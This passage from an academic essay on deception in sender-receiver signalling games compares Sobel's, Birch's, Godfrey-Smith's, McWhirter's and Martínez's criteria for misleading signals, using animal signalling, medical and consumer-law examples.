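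The opposite can also happen. In another new example, a patient has one of three infections, S1, S2 or S3. Drug A1 cures S1 and S2, and drug A3 cures only S3. A cure is worth 10 and a failure 0. The patient has S1, but the doctor assigns the three infections probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, so A1 has an expected payoff of 4 and A3 has one of 6. The doctor would prescribe A3, which would fail.

A test result then moves the probabilities to (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). This shift occurs if the test always gives that result in S2, one time in nine in S1, and one time in eighteen in S3. The doctor now falsely believes that the patient probably has S2. This belief raises the expected payoff of A1 to 8, against only 2 for A3, so the doctor prescribes A1 and cures the patient. The payoff rises from 0 to 10, although the true state has become less probable. The logarithmic score worsens from 1.74 to 2.32,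 the Brier score from 0.86 to 1.04, and the spherical score from 0.56 to 0.70.

A defender of the action criterion could say that the difference between S1 and S2 doesn't matter, because each drug has the same payoff in both. If the doctor's list combined them into one state, the test would raise the probability of the truth from 0.4 to 0.8, and accuracy and payoff would agree. This reply works for the doctor but not for M2, because no two types of female have the same payoffs for the male and so none can be combined in this way.

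Under the action criterion, whether a signal counts as misleading also depends on what the receiver does. In the mating display, a low-quality male harms the female only if she accepts him, so Shea and colleagues call the display only attempted deception if she refuses. That distinction makes sense for deception, but the display has the same effect on her probabilities in both cases. If it misled her about his quality, it did so before she decided whether to mate with him.

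### Lies, deception and damage

In *Lying and Deception in Games*, the economist Joel Sobel (2019) defines a lie by what the sender says, deception by what the receiver comes to believe, and damage by what the receiver then does.

A signal with an accepted meaning of the form "the state is in this set" is true if the set contains the true state and a lie if it does not. It is the whole truth if the set contains only the true state. A signal with no accepted meaning is neither true nor a lie. This definition does not depend on how the receiver interprets the signal. Inflated claims about a product and the bazaar vendor's claims are therefore lies even if buyers fully expect and discount them, but Sobel does not call them deceptive.

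For deception, Sobel compares the receiver's beliefs after the signal with the beliefs that another available signal would have produced. M is deceptive in state S if there is another signal N, after which S has a probability above zero, such that

P(· | M) = p × P(· | N) + (1 − p) × R,

where p is at least 0 and less than 1, and R is a set of probabilities that gives S zero. The dot stands for each state in turn. The beliefs after M are thus a mixture of the beliefs after N and some completely wrong beliefs. Equivalently, replacing N with M multiplies the probability of the true state by a factor no larger than that of any false state.

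M is strongly deceptive if the beliefs after N differ from those after M and lie on the straight line from them to the truth:

P(· | N) = p × P(· | M) + (1 − p) × T,

where T gives the true state a probability of 1. With two states, every deceptive signal is strongly deceptive. With more states, strong deception is unusual, because three sets of probabilities rarely lie on one line.

Sobel's examples do not include the three-state game, but his definitions apply to it. Suppose an amphibious female sends M1 in the mixing system. The posterior, (7/9, 2/9, 0), is a weighted average of the posterior after M2, with weight 2/7, and certainty that she is terrestrial, with weight 5/7. M1 is therefore both deceptive and strongly deceptive. In the pooling system, the only other signal is M2, which gives S2 a probability of zero, so M1 is not deceptive. Fallis and Lewis reach the same verdicts by comparing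 posteriors with priors.

However, whether pooling counts as deceptive can depend on a signal that nobody sends. Suppose there is a third signal that no female sends, but that the male would take as proof that the sender is amphibious. He would respond by going to the water, where she gets 2 instead of 10, so she still prefers M1 and the system is still an equilibrium. M1 is now deceptive in S2 because she could have told him her type, even though neither of them behaves any differently.

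### Deception at equilibrium

Sobel proves that a sender with a finite number of signals always has a strategy that is not deceptive. There is also no deception if the receiver's beliefs are the same after every signal, or if the sender uses a separate signal for each state and the receiver knows it.

Between these extremes, deception can occur at equilibrium. In one of Sobel's examples, the sender always sends B in the first of two states, and sometimes A and sometimes B in the second. Sending A would reveal the second state, so sending B in that state is strongly deceptive. The receiver knows the sender's strategy and draws the correct inference from B, but the sender can still exploit the remaining uncertainty. Bluffing in poker works the same way. Some economists call beliefs false only if they conflict with the prior information and the sender's strategy, which makes deception at equilibrium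 impossible by definition.

Sobel also considers the standard economic model of cheap talk, in which signals do not directly affect payoffs and the sender always wants a somewhat higher act than the receiver does. Any pattern of states and acts that occurs in equilibrium in this model can arise without deception. The proof assumes that the receiver interprets any unused signal as if it were one in use, so the sender has no more informative signal to withhold.

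Experiments also distinguish lying from deception. Blazquiz-Pulido, Polonio and Bilancini (2024), in *Who's the deceiver?*, studied a game in which the sender knows which of two options is better for the receiver and has the opposite interest. A sender who expects distrust can try to deceive by telling the truth. Earlier researchers had identified such senders by asking what they expected the receiver to choose. Blazquiz-Pulido and colleagues added a second game in which the message determined the payments, so that trust played no part. Comparing behaviour in the two games, they concluded that 62.5 per cent of senders had meant to deceive in the first, against 49.1 per cent by the older method. About 40 per cent of the senders who had seemed to deceive by telling the truth turned out to be honest and merely expected distrust. Most of those who had seemed to lie for the receiver's benefit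 had meant to deceive and had given a false excuse afterwards.

### When deception must do harm

Sobel calls a signal damaging if another available signal would have led the receiver to an act with a higher payoff in the true state. This is an action criterion with a fourth baseline. Sobel prefers it to a comparison with the prior because that comparison can count a signal as deceptive even when the receiver's beliefs do not depend on the signal. Outside equilibrium, the comparison with the prior can also leave the sender with no way to avoid deceiving.

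The new baseline handles the cautious-act example well. M1 is not damaging in S2, because M2 would have been worse. Sobel proves that in common-interest games, no signal that the sender uses at equilibrium is damaging. The results are stranger in the three-state game. An amphibious female who sends M1 under pooling damages the male, because M2 would have sent him to the water, though by convincing him that she was aquatic. Under mixing, M2 is likewise damaging in S2, although it is not deceptive, because M3 would have brought him 10. Her signal thus counts as damaging under this baseline because she did not send one that would have made him certain of a falsehood.

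Such cases depend on the receiver's payoffs. Suppose instead that each state has its own correct act and every other act has a payoff of zero. Sobel shows that, ignoring ties between best acts, for every deceptive signal some other signal would then have served the receiver at least as well. For every signal that is not deceptive, there are payoffs of this kind under which it serves the receiver better than any other signal would have. The male's payoffs are not of this kind, because water is the best choice for two types and the beach is a good second choice for two.

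For receivers in general, only strong deception guarantees harm, provided that the better signal would have changed the receiver's act. When beliefs move in a straight line towards the truth, the true state becomes more probable and the false states keep the same proportions among themselves. If this change makes the receiver switch acts, the new act must be better in the true state. M2 in the mixing system does not move the male's beliefs in a straight line from his prior, because it rules out S3 while leaving S1 possible, so it can improve his probabilities and still worsen his choice.

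In *On the Relation Between Damage and Deception*, Sobel (2023) extends these results by matching each of several ways of ranking beliefs with a kind of receiver. In each row of the table, the worse belief never gives receivers of that kind a higher payoff in the true state, and gives some a lower one.

| What makes one belief worse than another | Kind of receiver |
|---|---|
| The better belief lies on the straight line from the worse one to the truth | Any receiver |
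| The true state's odds are no better against any false state, and worse against at least one | One correct act for each state, and no payoff from other acts |
| The true state has a lower probability | Logarithmic payoffs |
| A bad offer seems more likely to be good, or a good one more likely to be bad | Accepts or rejects an offer, with a fixed gain from good offers and a fixed loss from bad ones |

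A receiver with logarithmic payoffs is like a gambler who divides a stake among the states and whose payoff is the logarithm of the share on the true state. The gambler does best to divide the stake in proportion to the states' probabilities, so the payoff is the logarithm of the true state's probability, which is the logarithmic measure with its sign reversed. For this special kind of receiver, then, the criterion that counts only the true state's probability is also an action criterion.

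This scheme explains why accuracy and payoff often agree even though they are different. It is also useful in practice, since a regulator may know what kind of decision consumers face. The US Federal Trade Commission counts a practice as deceptive only if it misleads consumers who act reasonably and has a material effect on them. In one case, Kellogg's advertised that children who ate Frosted Mini-Wheats were 20 per cent more attentive than children who skipped breakfast. The company had a study to support this, but half the children in it had shown no increase. Sobel treats the unjustified impression of the cereal's benefits as the deception and buying too much cereal as the damage, so harm is a consequence of deception rather than part of its definition. A regulator still has good reason to require both deception and harm, because its purpose is to protect consumers.

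### Deception that helps the receiver

If a misleading signal must harm the receiver, a white lie that benefits the receiver can't be misleading. Birch gives the example of a student who asks whether their essay is the worst in the class. The teacher says it isn't, although it is. The student may be happier and work better as a result, but has still been misled about the essay.

Fallis and Lewis argue for dropping receiver cost from the definition of deception, partly because of white lies and partly because the cost, unlike the sender's benefit, doesn't help explain why the sender sends the signal. Artiga and Paternotte add that the cost can be hard to establish even in a clear case. After a chimpanzee named Yeroen was hurt in a fight with his rival Nikkie, he limped only when Nikkie was around. If the limp kept Nikkie from attacking, it deceived him, but nobody knows whether Nikkie lost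 anything by holding back.

Birch explains why many biologists include harm anyway. They want to avoid attributing false content to animal signals, but without some further condition their definitions would cover every signal that an animal uses in more than one situation. Birch instead proposes exploitation as the condition, which doesn't require the sender to gain or the receiver to lose. A signal is deceptive in the actual state if it meets three requirements. It makes some other state more probable, it produces a response that receivers have only because the response benefits them in that other state, and it is part of a strategy that natural selection has maintained at least partly because of what the response achieves in the actual state.

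Birch's example is the southern pied babbler, a Kalahari bird that lives in family groups. Adults give a "purr call" when they feed nestlings, and the nestlings associate the call with food by the time they are 14 days old. Hungry nestlings beg more in response to it, and nestlings learn the association faster if researchers play recordings of the call at every feed. After the young leave the nest, adults also use the call when they have no food. In the minutes after an alarm call, the purr call draws fledglings towards the adult and away from the predator.

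The fledgling approaches because the call has meant food in the past, but this time there is no food. It still does better than if it had stayed put, and it may do what it would have done if it had understood the danger. If so, the call does not mislead by either the uninformed-act or the full-knowledge baseline. By Birch's definition, the call is deceptive, and also cooperative because the fledgling benefits. It would be altruistic only if it reduced the caller's lifetime reproduction, for instance by attracting the predator. That is possible when the caller is not the fledgling's parent, but researchers have not established it.

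On Birch's account, whether the call is deceptive depends on why the fledgling responds. At first, it responds only because approaching has brought food. But approaching also saves fledglings from predators, so natural selection or learning could come to favour the response for that reason too. The call would then stop being deceptive by Birch's definition, even if the adults kept using it as before.

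## Criteria based on how a signal is normally used

Birch's definition of deception depends on how receivers came to respond to a signal, while two other proposals depend on how senders use the signal now. Both proposals compare a particular use with the general practice, regardless of whether the signal moved the receiver's probabilities away from the truth.

### Uses that maintain a signal

Godfrey-Smith starts from a case that Skyrms took from Cheney and Seyfarth's work on vervet monkeys. A male gives an alarm call when there is no predator, which interferes with the arrival of a rival male. The trick works because other monkeys respond to the call, which often accompanies a real predator. True alarms therefore help to keep the practice going, while false alarms would undermine it if they became common. Godfrey-Smith calls the true alarms maintaining uses of the signal and the false ones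 non-maintaining uses, which he considers deceptive.

The payoffs used earlier for snake calls show where the limit might lie. There is a snake nearby one day in ten. Climbing a tree pays a monkey 6 with a snake and 8 without one, and feeding pays 0 and 10. Let p be the probability of a snake given the call. Climbing is then worth 6p + 8(1 − p) and feeding 10(1 − p), so climbing is better as long as p is above 1/4. If monkeys call whenever there is a snake, and also on a fraction f of the other days, then

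p = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9f),

which stays above 1/4 until f reaches 1/3. The group will put up with almost three false alarms for every true one. Beyond that point a monkey does better to ignore the call, and true alarms stop working along with the false ones.

A non-maintaining use can last indefinitely if it stays below the limit. Artiga and Paternotte compare it with lying, since a society in which everyone lied might collapse, but every human society seems to have contained some liars. They also mention male scorpion flies that imitate females to get the insects other males offer in courtship. This imitation has never spread to all males, but Artiga and Paternotte have no doubt that it is an adaptation.

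This proposal can disagree with Birch's, which counts the babblers' purr call as deceptive when adults use it to draw fledglings away from a predator. Under this proposal, that use is maintaining and therefore not deceptive, because approaching would remain the fledglings' best response however often adults used the call this way. But fledglings that had learned to approach only for food might eventually stop, so the classification also depends on whether "undermine" refers to the receiver's best response or to what the receiver would actually learn.

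### Two ways to make the idea exact

Godfrey-Smith gives no formula, but Fallis and Lewis suggest one. Suppose the receiver responds to signal M with act A. The use of M in state S is non-maintaining if there is some higher probability of the sender sending M in S at which another act would serve the receiver better than A. False snake calls meet this condition, since feeding becomes the better response once f passes 1/3. A low-quality male's mating display also meets it. At the equilibrium described earlier, females are indifferent between accepting and refusing a male that displays, so refusing would be better if low-quality males displayed any more often.

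The test has a gap, because it varies how often the sender uses M in S but not how often S occurs. Suppose that monkeys always call when there is a snake or a rival male approaches, and never otherwise. Suppose also that rivals approach on one day in twenty, never when there is a snake. The monkeys already call every time a rival approaches, so they can't do so more often, and the test counts these false alarms as a maintaining use. Yet if rivals came on more than three days in ten, the other monkeys would do better to ignore the call.

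Letting S become more common too would close the gap, but it would change how the pooling system is classified. The male's best response to M1 would be the water if amphibious females outnumbered terrestrial ones by more than four to one, and dry land if terrestrial females outnumbered amphibious ones by as much. Both uses of M1 would therefore count as non-maintaining, whereas Godfrey-Smith offers this system as one in which all uses of M1 help equally to maintain the signalling.

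*Deception in Sender–Receiver Games* (Martínez 2015) sets a more demanding test, which Fallis and Lewis report. Sending M in S is non-maintaining if and only if always doing so would make the receiver, who now responds differently to at least some signals, respond to all of them in the same way. False snake calls meet this condition too. If monkeys gave the call every day, the others would keep feeding when they heard it, just as they do when they hear nothing.

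Martínez presents games in which deceptive signals can become arbitrarily frequent without undermining the transfer of information. If this is right, deceptive uses of a signal need not be non-maintaining. In one of these games, the deceptive signal is M3, sent in S1. Fallis and Lewis agree that if the sender always sent M3 in S1, the receiver would still respond differently to different signals. But the receiver would abandon its earlier response to M3 and always respond to M3 with A2. By Fallis and Lewis's test, sending M3 in S1 is therefore non-maintaining, so the game is not a counterexample to Godfrey-Smith.

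They also argue that Martínez's test gives the wrong result for another of his games, in which he considers M1 in S2 non-maintaining. The sender always sends M1 in every other state, so if it always sent M1 in S2 as well, the receiver would get no other signal and would always perform the same act. The receiver would still be listening, though, because a different signal, if one arrived, would lead to a different act. So M1 in S2 does not meet Martínez's condition, although it does meet Fallis and Lewis's.

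The argument about M3 does not refute Martínez's main result, since the sender and receiver keep communicating however frequent the deceptive signal becomes. The two sides disagree about whether communication as a whole has to break down or only the response to one signal. Godfrey-Smith writes of uses that would undermine "the sender-receiver configuration", which could mean either.

### Both tests on the mixing system

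Fallis and Lewis use the mixing system of the three-state game to argue that non-maintaining use is neither necessary nor sufficient for deception. An amphibious female sends M1 with probability 2/9, and M1 then makes the male's probabilities less accurate. If she sent it every time, the probabilities of S1, S2 and S3 after M1 would be (7/16, 9/16, 0). Dry land would be worth 4.4 to the male, the water 5.6 and the beach still 8, so he would go to the beach. He would do the same at every frequency between 2/9 and 1, so this is a maintaining use of a signal that, on Fallis and Lewis's view, misleads.

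She sends M2 with probability 7/9, and M2 makes his probabilities more accurate. If she sent it with probability above 8/9, the probability that a female sending M2 was amphibious would exceed 4/5, and the male would do better to take her to the water. M2 in S2 is therefore a non-maintaining use of a signal that informs him. One might try to exclude this case by requiring that the receiver go back to what he would have done without any signal. Fallis and Lewis reply that the male "stops listening" to the sender in exactly this way, since he would choose the water without a signal.

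That description is doubtful. The male goes to the water because M2 has become strong evidence that the female is amphibious, although the water is also his best choice when he knows nothing. The test also leaves out the change in his response to M1. As fewer amphibious females send M1, it becomes a more reliable sign of a terrestrial female, and he eventually responds to it by choosing dry land.

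| Use that becomes more frequent | Frequency now | Male's response to that signal | Male's response to the other signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 in S2 | 2/9 | Beach throughout | Changes from beach to dry land above 17/18 |
| M2 in S2 | 7/9 | Changes from beach to water above 8/9 | Changes from beach to dry land above 29/36 |

If amphibious females always sent M2, the male would take M1 senders to dry land and M2 senders to the water, and would average 9.3 instead of 8.7. He would make more use of the signals than before, so more honest signalling would not undermine communication. It would, however, undermine the equilibrium that brings both types of female to the beach, because an amphibious female would get 2 from M2 instead of 10.

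The versions of the test give different results. Under Fallis and Lewis's version, the non-maintaining uses are M2 in S2 and, by symmetry, M1 in S1, the two uses that point to the female's own type. If a change in any of the male's responses counts, all four uses of M1 and M2 by terrestrial and amphibious females are non-maintaining. Under Martínez's version, none of them is, because in every case the male would still respond to some signals differently from others. No version counts only the two uses that reduce accuracy, M1 in S2 and M2 in S1, as non-maintaining.

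Fallis and Lewis's example outside equilibrium adds a further difficulty. Terrestrial females always send M1, and selection leads amphibious females to send it more and more often until they always do. Dry land is always at least as good a response to M1 as any other, so this is a maintaining use. When amphibious females send M1 with probability v, the posterior probability of S2 after M1 is v/(1 + v), which is below its prior of 1/3 as long as v is below 1/2. By the logarithmic measure, M1 therefore misleads about an amphibious female at first, but stops misleading once v reaches 1/2. Fallis and Lewis cite the philosopher J. L. Mackie's observation that deception practised too often is likely to stop working. In this example, however, M1 still brings amphibious females the response they gain from after it has stopped making the male's probabilities less accurate.

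### Misuse relative to a population

McWhirter (2016), in *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, compares a sender with the other senders in a population. The receiver knows how the average sender uses each signal, and responds accordingly, but does not know the strategy of the individual who is signalling. Suppose that this individual, G, sends M in the true state S. G misuses M if both of these inequalities hold, the second for at least one false state S′:

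P(S | M from G) > P(S | M from the population)

P(S′ | M from the population) > P(S′ | M from G)

The probabilities given "M from G" are those that a receiver who knew G's strategy would have. The inequalities therefore mean that the actual receiver, who goes by the average, gives the true state too little probability and some false state too much. The second inequality follows from the first. The probabilities of all the states sum to 1, so if the true state is more probable given M from G, some false state must be less probable. Like Skyrms, McWhirter also requires that the sender benefit and the receiver lose for a signal to count as deceptive.

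Fallis and Lewis grant that the definition fits familiar cases. If most people say "I love you" only when it is true, someone who says it falsely for their own advantage relies on everyone else's honesty. McWhirter applies the definition to chicks that beg for food in the Sir Philip Sidney game. At the hybrid equilibrium described earlier, one sender in four is needy, the needy always beg, and the healthy beg a third of the time, so half of those that beg are needy. The healthy chicks' average could come from a population in which two-thirds of chicks beg only when they are needy and one-third always beg.

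| Chick that is begging | Probability of its true condition, given its own strategy | Given the population's average strategy | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begs only when needy, and is needy | 1 | 1/2 | yes |
| Always begs, and is healthy | 3/4 | 1/2 | yes |
| Always begs, and is needy | 1/4 | 1/2 | no |

The honest chick misuses the signal as much as the healthy chick that always begs, because a parent who knew the honest chick's strategy could be certain of its need. The conditions on benefit and loss distinguish the two. At this equilibrium, the parent feeds only two begging chicks in five. A parent that knew the honest chick's condition would always feed it, so the honest chick gains nothing from the parent's ignorance. The healthy chick does gain, because a parent that knew its condition would not feed it.

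Suppose instead that every chick begs a third of the time when it is healthy. The parent hears the same mixture of true and false begging and does equally well, but no chick departs from the average, so there is no misuse. McWhirter accepts this consequence. In a passage that Artiga and Paternotte quote, he reasons that nobody in a uniform population uses a signal misleadingly, because receivers have learned to react to how senders use it. Fallis and Lewis object that if every female in the mixing system follows the same mixed strategy, none of them can misuse M1, yet M1 still makes the male's probabilities less accurate when an amphibious female sends it. They also note that the definition requires at least two senders, since a lone sender's practice is the average.

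The same issue arises for another example in McWhirter's dissertation, *Deception and Formal Models of Communication*: the bluffing of stomatopods, which are small crustaceans. According to a University of Rochester press release, a biologist named Adams watched hundreds of confrontations between stomatopods and concluded that weaker ones can deceive stronger ones. If all stomatopods threaten when they are strong, a weak one that threatens misuses the signal only if it bluffs more readily than average, so none of them misuses it if they all bluff equally readily when weak.

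### The rogue sender

Fallis and Lewis also argue that a sender can misuse a signal without misleading anyone. Suppose that three states are equally probable, and that senders in the population always send M1 in S1 and S2 and send it half the time in S3. M1 then moves the receiver's probabilities from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). A rogue sender always sends M1 in S1 and S2 but never in S3, so a receiver who knew this strategy would move to (1/2, 1/2, 0).

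Suppose S1 is the true state and the rogue sends M1. Both inequalities hold, since 1/2 is greater than 2/5 for the true state and 1/5 is greater than 0 for S3, so the rogue has misused M1. But the receiver doesn't know that the sender is unusual, so it moves to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) as always, which improves its accuracy on every standard measure.

The rogue sends M1 in S1, as every other sender would, and with the same effect on the receiver. Its behaviour differs only in S3, where it is more reliable than the population's. Birch raises the same objection in general terms, arguing that a sender might misuse a signal simply because it has found a way to convey more information than the average sender can.

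A defender of Skyrms could object that M1 does mislead in this example, since it raises the probability of S2. The objection doesn't apply if the population always sends M1 in S1 and half the time in each of the other states, while the rogue sends it only in S1. When S1 is true, M1 then moves the receiver's probabilities to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). This lowers the probability of every false state, so the signal doesn't mislead by Skyrms's criterion. The rogue still misuses it, because a receiver who knew the rogue's strategy would be certain of S1.

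The conditions on benefit and loss do not always exclude such cases. Suppose the mixing system comes from two lineages of females. In one, which makes up 7/9 of the population, females send M1 if they are terrestrial and M2 if they are amphibious. In the other, they do the reverse. When a terrestrial female of the larger lineage sends M1, the male's probability that she is terrestrial rises from 1/3 to 7/9. He would be certain of it if he knew her lineage, so she misuses M1. She gets 10 instead of the 2 she would get if he knew her type, and he gets 8 instead of 10. She meets all of McWhirter's conditions for deception, even though her signal makes the male much more confident of the truth.

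Artiga and Paternotte criticize the definition on different grounds. If a sudden mutation causes part of a population to misuse an existing signal, this could be deception immediately by McWhirter's definition. Artiga and Paternotte regard it as more like a collective error, because the mutation did not spread as a result of its effect on receivers. One could reply that if the misuse benefits the senders, selection will favour it from then on. They answer that this concerns only the future, whereas in their view a trait's past determines whether it is deceptive. This objection to misuse as an account of deception has less force against misuse as an account of misleading, because a signal can mislead by mistake.

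### Whether the counterexamples assume the accuracy view

Fallis and Lewis's counterexamples assume that nobody deceives without misleading, and that a signal misleads only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate. Godfrey-Smith and McWhirter define deception without the second assumption. A gain or loss of accuracy therefore can't by itself refute their definitions, and each counterexample needs other support.

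The verdict that M2 in S2 informs the male has plenty of such support. Skyrms's criterion gives the same result, and it would be strange to accuse a female of misleading a male by indicating her real type. This case refutes Fallis and Lewis's version of the maintaining test, but not Martínez's.

M1 in S2 is more open to dispute. Skyrms, Sobel and Birch (in his account of content) agree with Fallis and Lewis that something is wrong with the signal. But M1 and M2 both bring the male to the beach, so the difference between them affects neither his acts nor anyone's payoffs. A theory about what keeps signalling going doesn't need to include that difference, and functional content doesn't reflect it either. Godfrey-Smith could therefore say that nobody in the mixing system deceives anyone. That is defensible as a view of deception but harder to accept as a view of misleading, because the male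 ends up 78 per cent confident that an amphibious female is terrestrial.

The objection to McWhirter about uniform populations doesn't depend on a measure of accuracy either. Fallis and Lewis hold that deception should be possible at the poker table even when the victim knows that the other player engages in it. If all players bluffed equally often, no one would misuse a big bet in McWhirter's sense. But a player who bet big on a weak hand would make an opponent think a strong hand more likely than before. With only two states, strong and weak, this takes the opponent further from the truth on every measure. To resist the example, McWhirter would have to say that bluffing stops being misleading once everyone does it equally often.

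No single definition may match all our judgments about which signals are deceptive. The online essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* notes that *Games in the Philosophy of Biology*, by the philosopher Cailin O'Connor, raises the possibility that no single concept underlies these judgments. Birch gives little weight to ordinary intuitions and asks whether a definition helps biologists find and study the right phenomena. By that standard the maintaining test has an advantage. Birch doubts that biologists could apply an accuracy measure in the field, but they could play recorded false alarms more and more often and see whether the monkeys stop responding.

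Such an experiment would not show why the monkeys stopped. In the snake example, false alarms undermine the call because they lower the probability of a snake given the call, until climbing is no longer the best response. Each false alarm also misleads the monkeys that hear it, by making a snake seem more likely than it was. It would mislead them even if snakes were so dangerous that climbing remained the best response however many false alarms there were. In that case false alarms would be a maintaining use, and the monkeys would keep climbing trees when there was no snake.

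## Whether withholding information is misleading

A false alarm makes a false state more probable and the true state less probable. Under pooling, the signal an amphibious female sends the male does not have this effect. It is true but leaves open whether she is terrestrial. Skyrms counts this signal as misleading, while most of his critics say she has only withheld information.

### Half the truth and half-truths

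In a passage that Godfrey-Smith quotes, Skyrms says that at the pooling equilibrium the sender "always manipulates the occupant of the receiver's role". Skyrms calls M1 a half-truth because when the female is terrestrial, it raises the probability that she is amphibious, and vice versa. These half-truths bring the male to the beach, but with accurate knowledge he would have gone to dry land or the water.

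Godfrey-Smith replies that M1 is true. It means "terrestrial or amphibious", which is logically weaker than what the female knows, but saying less than one could is not deceiving: "To tell half the truth is not to tell a half-truth." He thinks the amount of information in each signal just reflects how far the parties' interests match. An aquatic female wants what the male wants and sends a signal that carries 1.58 bits, while the other two types want something partly different and send one that carries 0.58 bits.

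Schauer and Zeckhauser (2009), in *Paltering*, discuss half-truths, which are true statements that people make to leave a false impression. Zeckhauser, a tournament bridge player, might say of a recent world championship that "we got to the finals", without adding that one pair in ten got that far. A listener who imagines that only a few pairs reached the final will think too highly of him. Schauer and Zeckhauser call such a statement a successful palter only if the listener forms a false impression.

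In the three-state game, M1 in the mixing system comes closest to a palter. When an amphibious female sends it, "terrestrial or amphibious" is true of her, but the male concludes that she is probably terrestrial. Under pooling, M1 gives him no new reason to favour terrestrial over amphibious.

An amphibious female who sends the pooled signal profits from revealing only that she is not aquatic. One can still call this manipulation of the male, but that describes her control over what he does, and Skyrms's criterion for misleading signals does not involve acts.

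### Keeping someone in the dark

Philosophers had a similar argument about belief well before anyone applied sender-receiver games to deception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chisholm and Feehan (1977) distinguished positive deception, in which the victim gains or keeps a false belief, from negative deception, in which the victim loses a true belief or fails to acquire one. Hiding part of the newspaper so that you won't read about a distant earthquake is negative deception. Chisholm and Feehan thought that people can also deceive by omission, such as by letting someone stay unaware of the earthquake.

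Mahon and Carson object that hiding a newspaper from someone leaves that person uninformed but does not deceive them. Not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from believing that it is Riga. Chisholm and Feehan admitted that Augustine and Aquinas did not describe hiding the truth as deception.

Fallis and Lewis side with Mahon and Carson, and cite Shea and colleagues' verdict on pooling in support. They also list Fallis's 2015 paper, *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception*, among the works that require a deceiver only to prevent someone from becoming better informed. Yet in that paper Fallis denies that Skyrms's signals mislead the receiver. The two claims are compatible if one can deceive without misleading. So even if Chisholm and Feehan are right about the word "deceive", it doesn't follow that withholding information misleads.

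The accuracy criterion agrees with neither side completely, because it treats destroying knowledge as misleading but not preventing it. Suppose S1 is true and a signal moves the receiver's probabilities from (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). A sender can produce this shift by always using the signal in S2 and S3 and using it one time in eight in S1. The receiver has lost a fairly confident true opinion without gaining a false one. For Mahon, this would be making someone ignorant. By the accuracy criterion, the signal misleads, since the receiver's inaccuracy rises on all three measures.

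Silence can also mislead. According to *Lying and Omissions* (2018), deceptive omissions can be just as misleading as outright lies, and silence can even be a lie when people would take it as communication. In a sender-receiver game, silence is another signal, and its effect depends on when senders use it.

Suppose that half the houses for sale have damp, and that sellers of dry houses never mention the subject. If sellers of damp houses admit to it three times out of four, the probability of damp given silence is

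(1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/5.

If enough sellers disclose damp that silence lowers the buyer's probability of it from 1/2 to 1/5, a seller who conceals damp misleads the buyer by Skyrms's criterion and by every accuracy measure. If no seller mentions damp, silence leaves the probability at 1/2, so the buyer learns nothing but is no further from the truth than before. The seller of a damp house stays silent in both cases, so whether that silence misleads depends on what other sellers do.

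### The bottleneck game

The pooling system combines a vague signal with a conflict of interest. The bottleneck game of Shea and colleagues has three equally probable states and two signals, but no conflict of interest. Each cell gives the payoff that both parties receive.

| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| S2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| S3 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

With a signal for each state, the parties would average (7 + 6 + 10)/3 = 7.7. With only two signals, two states must share one. If S1 and S2 share M1, the receiver's best response to it is A1, and the parties average (7 + 4 + 10)/3 = 7. Either of the other pairings would average 6. The best code therefore uses M1 for both S1 and S2, and the receiver never performs A2.

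By Skyrms's criterion, M1 still misleads in both S1 and S2, though Skyrms would not call it deceptive. The criterion therefore implies that a sender who shares the receiver's interests and uses the best code available misleads the receiver two times out of three.

Shea and colleagues call the pooled signal in the three-state game "strategic withholding of information", which they consider quite distinct from deception. One of their reasons is that the male never performs an act that suits only one state when another state obtains, since the beach is a reasonably good choice for both types that send M1. This reason is awkward to apply to the bottleneck game, where the receiver responds to M1 in S2 with A1, the best act only in S1. If such a mismatch were a sign of deception, the sender in the bottleneck game, whose interests are identical to the receiver's, would look more suspect than the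 sender in the three-state game, who has something to hide.

The word "withholding" also fits only the three-state game, because the sender in the bottleneck game has no way to say more. Fallis and Lewis assume that the females in the three-state game can use as many signals as they like, so only their interests keep terrestrial and amphibious females from using different ones.

### One channel with two users

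Martínez objects to judging signals one by one. He treats the sender and receiver as jointly operating a communication channel and asks how well the channel serves each of them. He uses rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with imperfect transmission.

The sender turns states into signals and the receiver turns signals into acts, much as an encoder and a decoder do at the two ends of a line. Together their strategies form a code, which gives the probability of each act in each state. The rate of the code is the mutual information between states and acts. To calculate it, take

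log2 [P(Aj | Si) / P(Aj)]

for each combination of state and act, and average the results, weighting each combination by how often it occurs. The rate is zero if the receiver acts in the same way whatever the state.

Engineers also need to know how bad each error is, and in a game the payoffs supply this. Martínez defines the distortion of an act in a state as

(highest payoff − actual payoff) / (highest payoff − lowest payoff).

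The rate-distortion function gives the lowest rate at which the average distortion can stay within a given limit. In the simplest game with three equally probable states, both parties get 1 if the act matches the state and 0 otherwise. Without communication, the receiver can only guess, and the average distortion is 2/3. Reducing it to zero takes log2 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. If the parties can tolerate an error one time in ten, about 1.02 bits are enough.

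When interests differ, the sender and receiver have separate distortion measures, and the function takes a limit for each. The information theorist Richard Blahut suggested this extension in 1972 for data that two users need for different purposes. Martínez applies it to the three-state game, where payoffs for both sexes run from 0 to 10, so a distortion of 0.2 means a payoff of 8.

| Code | Female's distortion (payoff) | Male's distortion (payoff) | Rate in bits |
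|---|---|---|---|
| No signals, always the water | 0.6 (4) | 0.333 (6.7) | 0 |
| Best for the female: the pooling system | 0 (10) | 0.133 (8.7) | 0.92 |
| Centre | 0.267 (7.3) | 0.067 (9.3) | 0.74 |
| Best for the male | 0.533 (4.7) | 0 (10) | 0.92 |

No code brings both distortions to zero. The best the two can do lies on a straight line from the pooling system to the male's ideal. When a terrestrial or amphibious female goes to the male's preferred place instead of the beach, she loses 8 and he gains 2, so along this line she loses four times what he gains.

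The male's ideal code needs only two signals, one for terrestrial females and one shared by amphibious and aquatic females. It has the same rate as the pooling system so, as Martínez points out, any problem with pooling is not that the females convey too little information. They convey whether they are aquatic, when the male would rather know whether they are terrestrial. Even under the male's ideal code, the shared signal raises the probability of a false state from 1/3 to 1/2 every time a female sends it, so it counts as misleading by Skyrms's criterion.

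### A fair code with a deceptive signal

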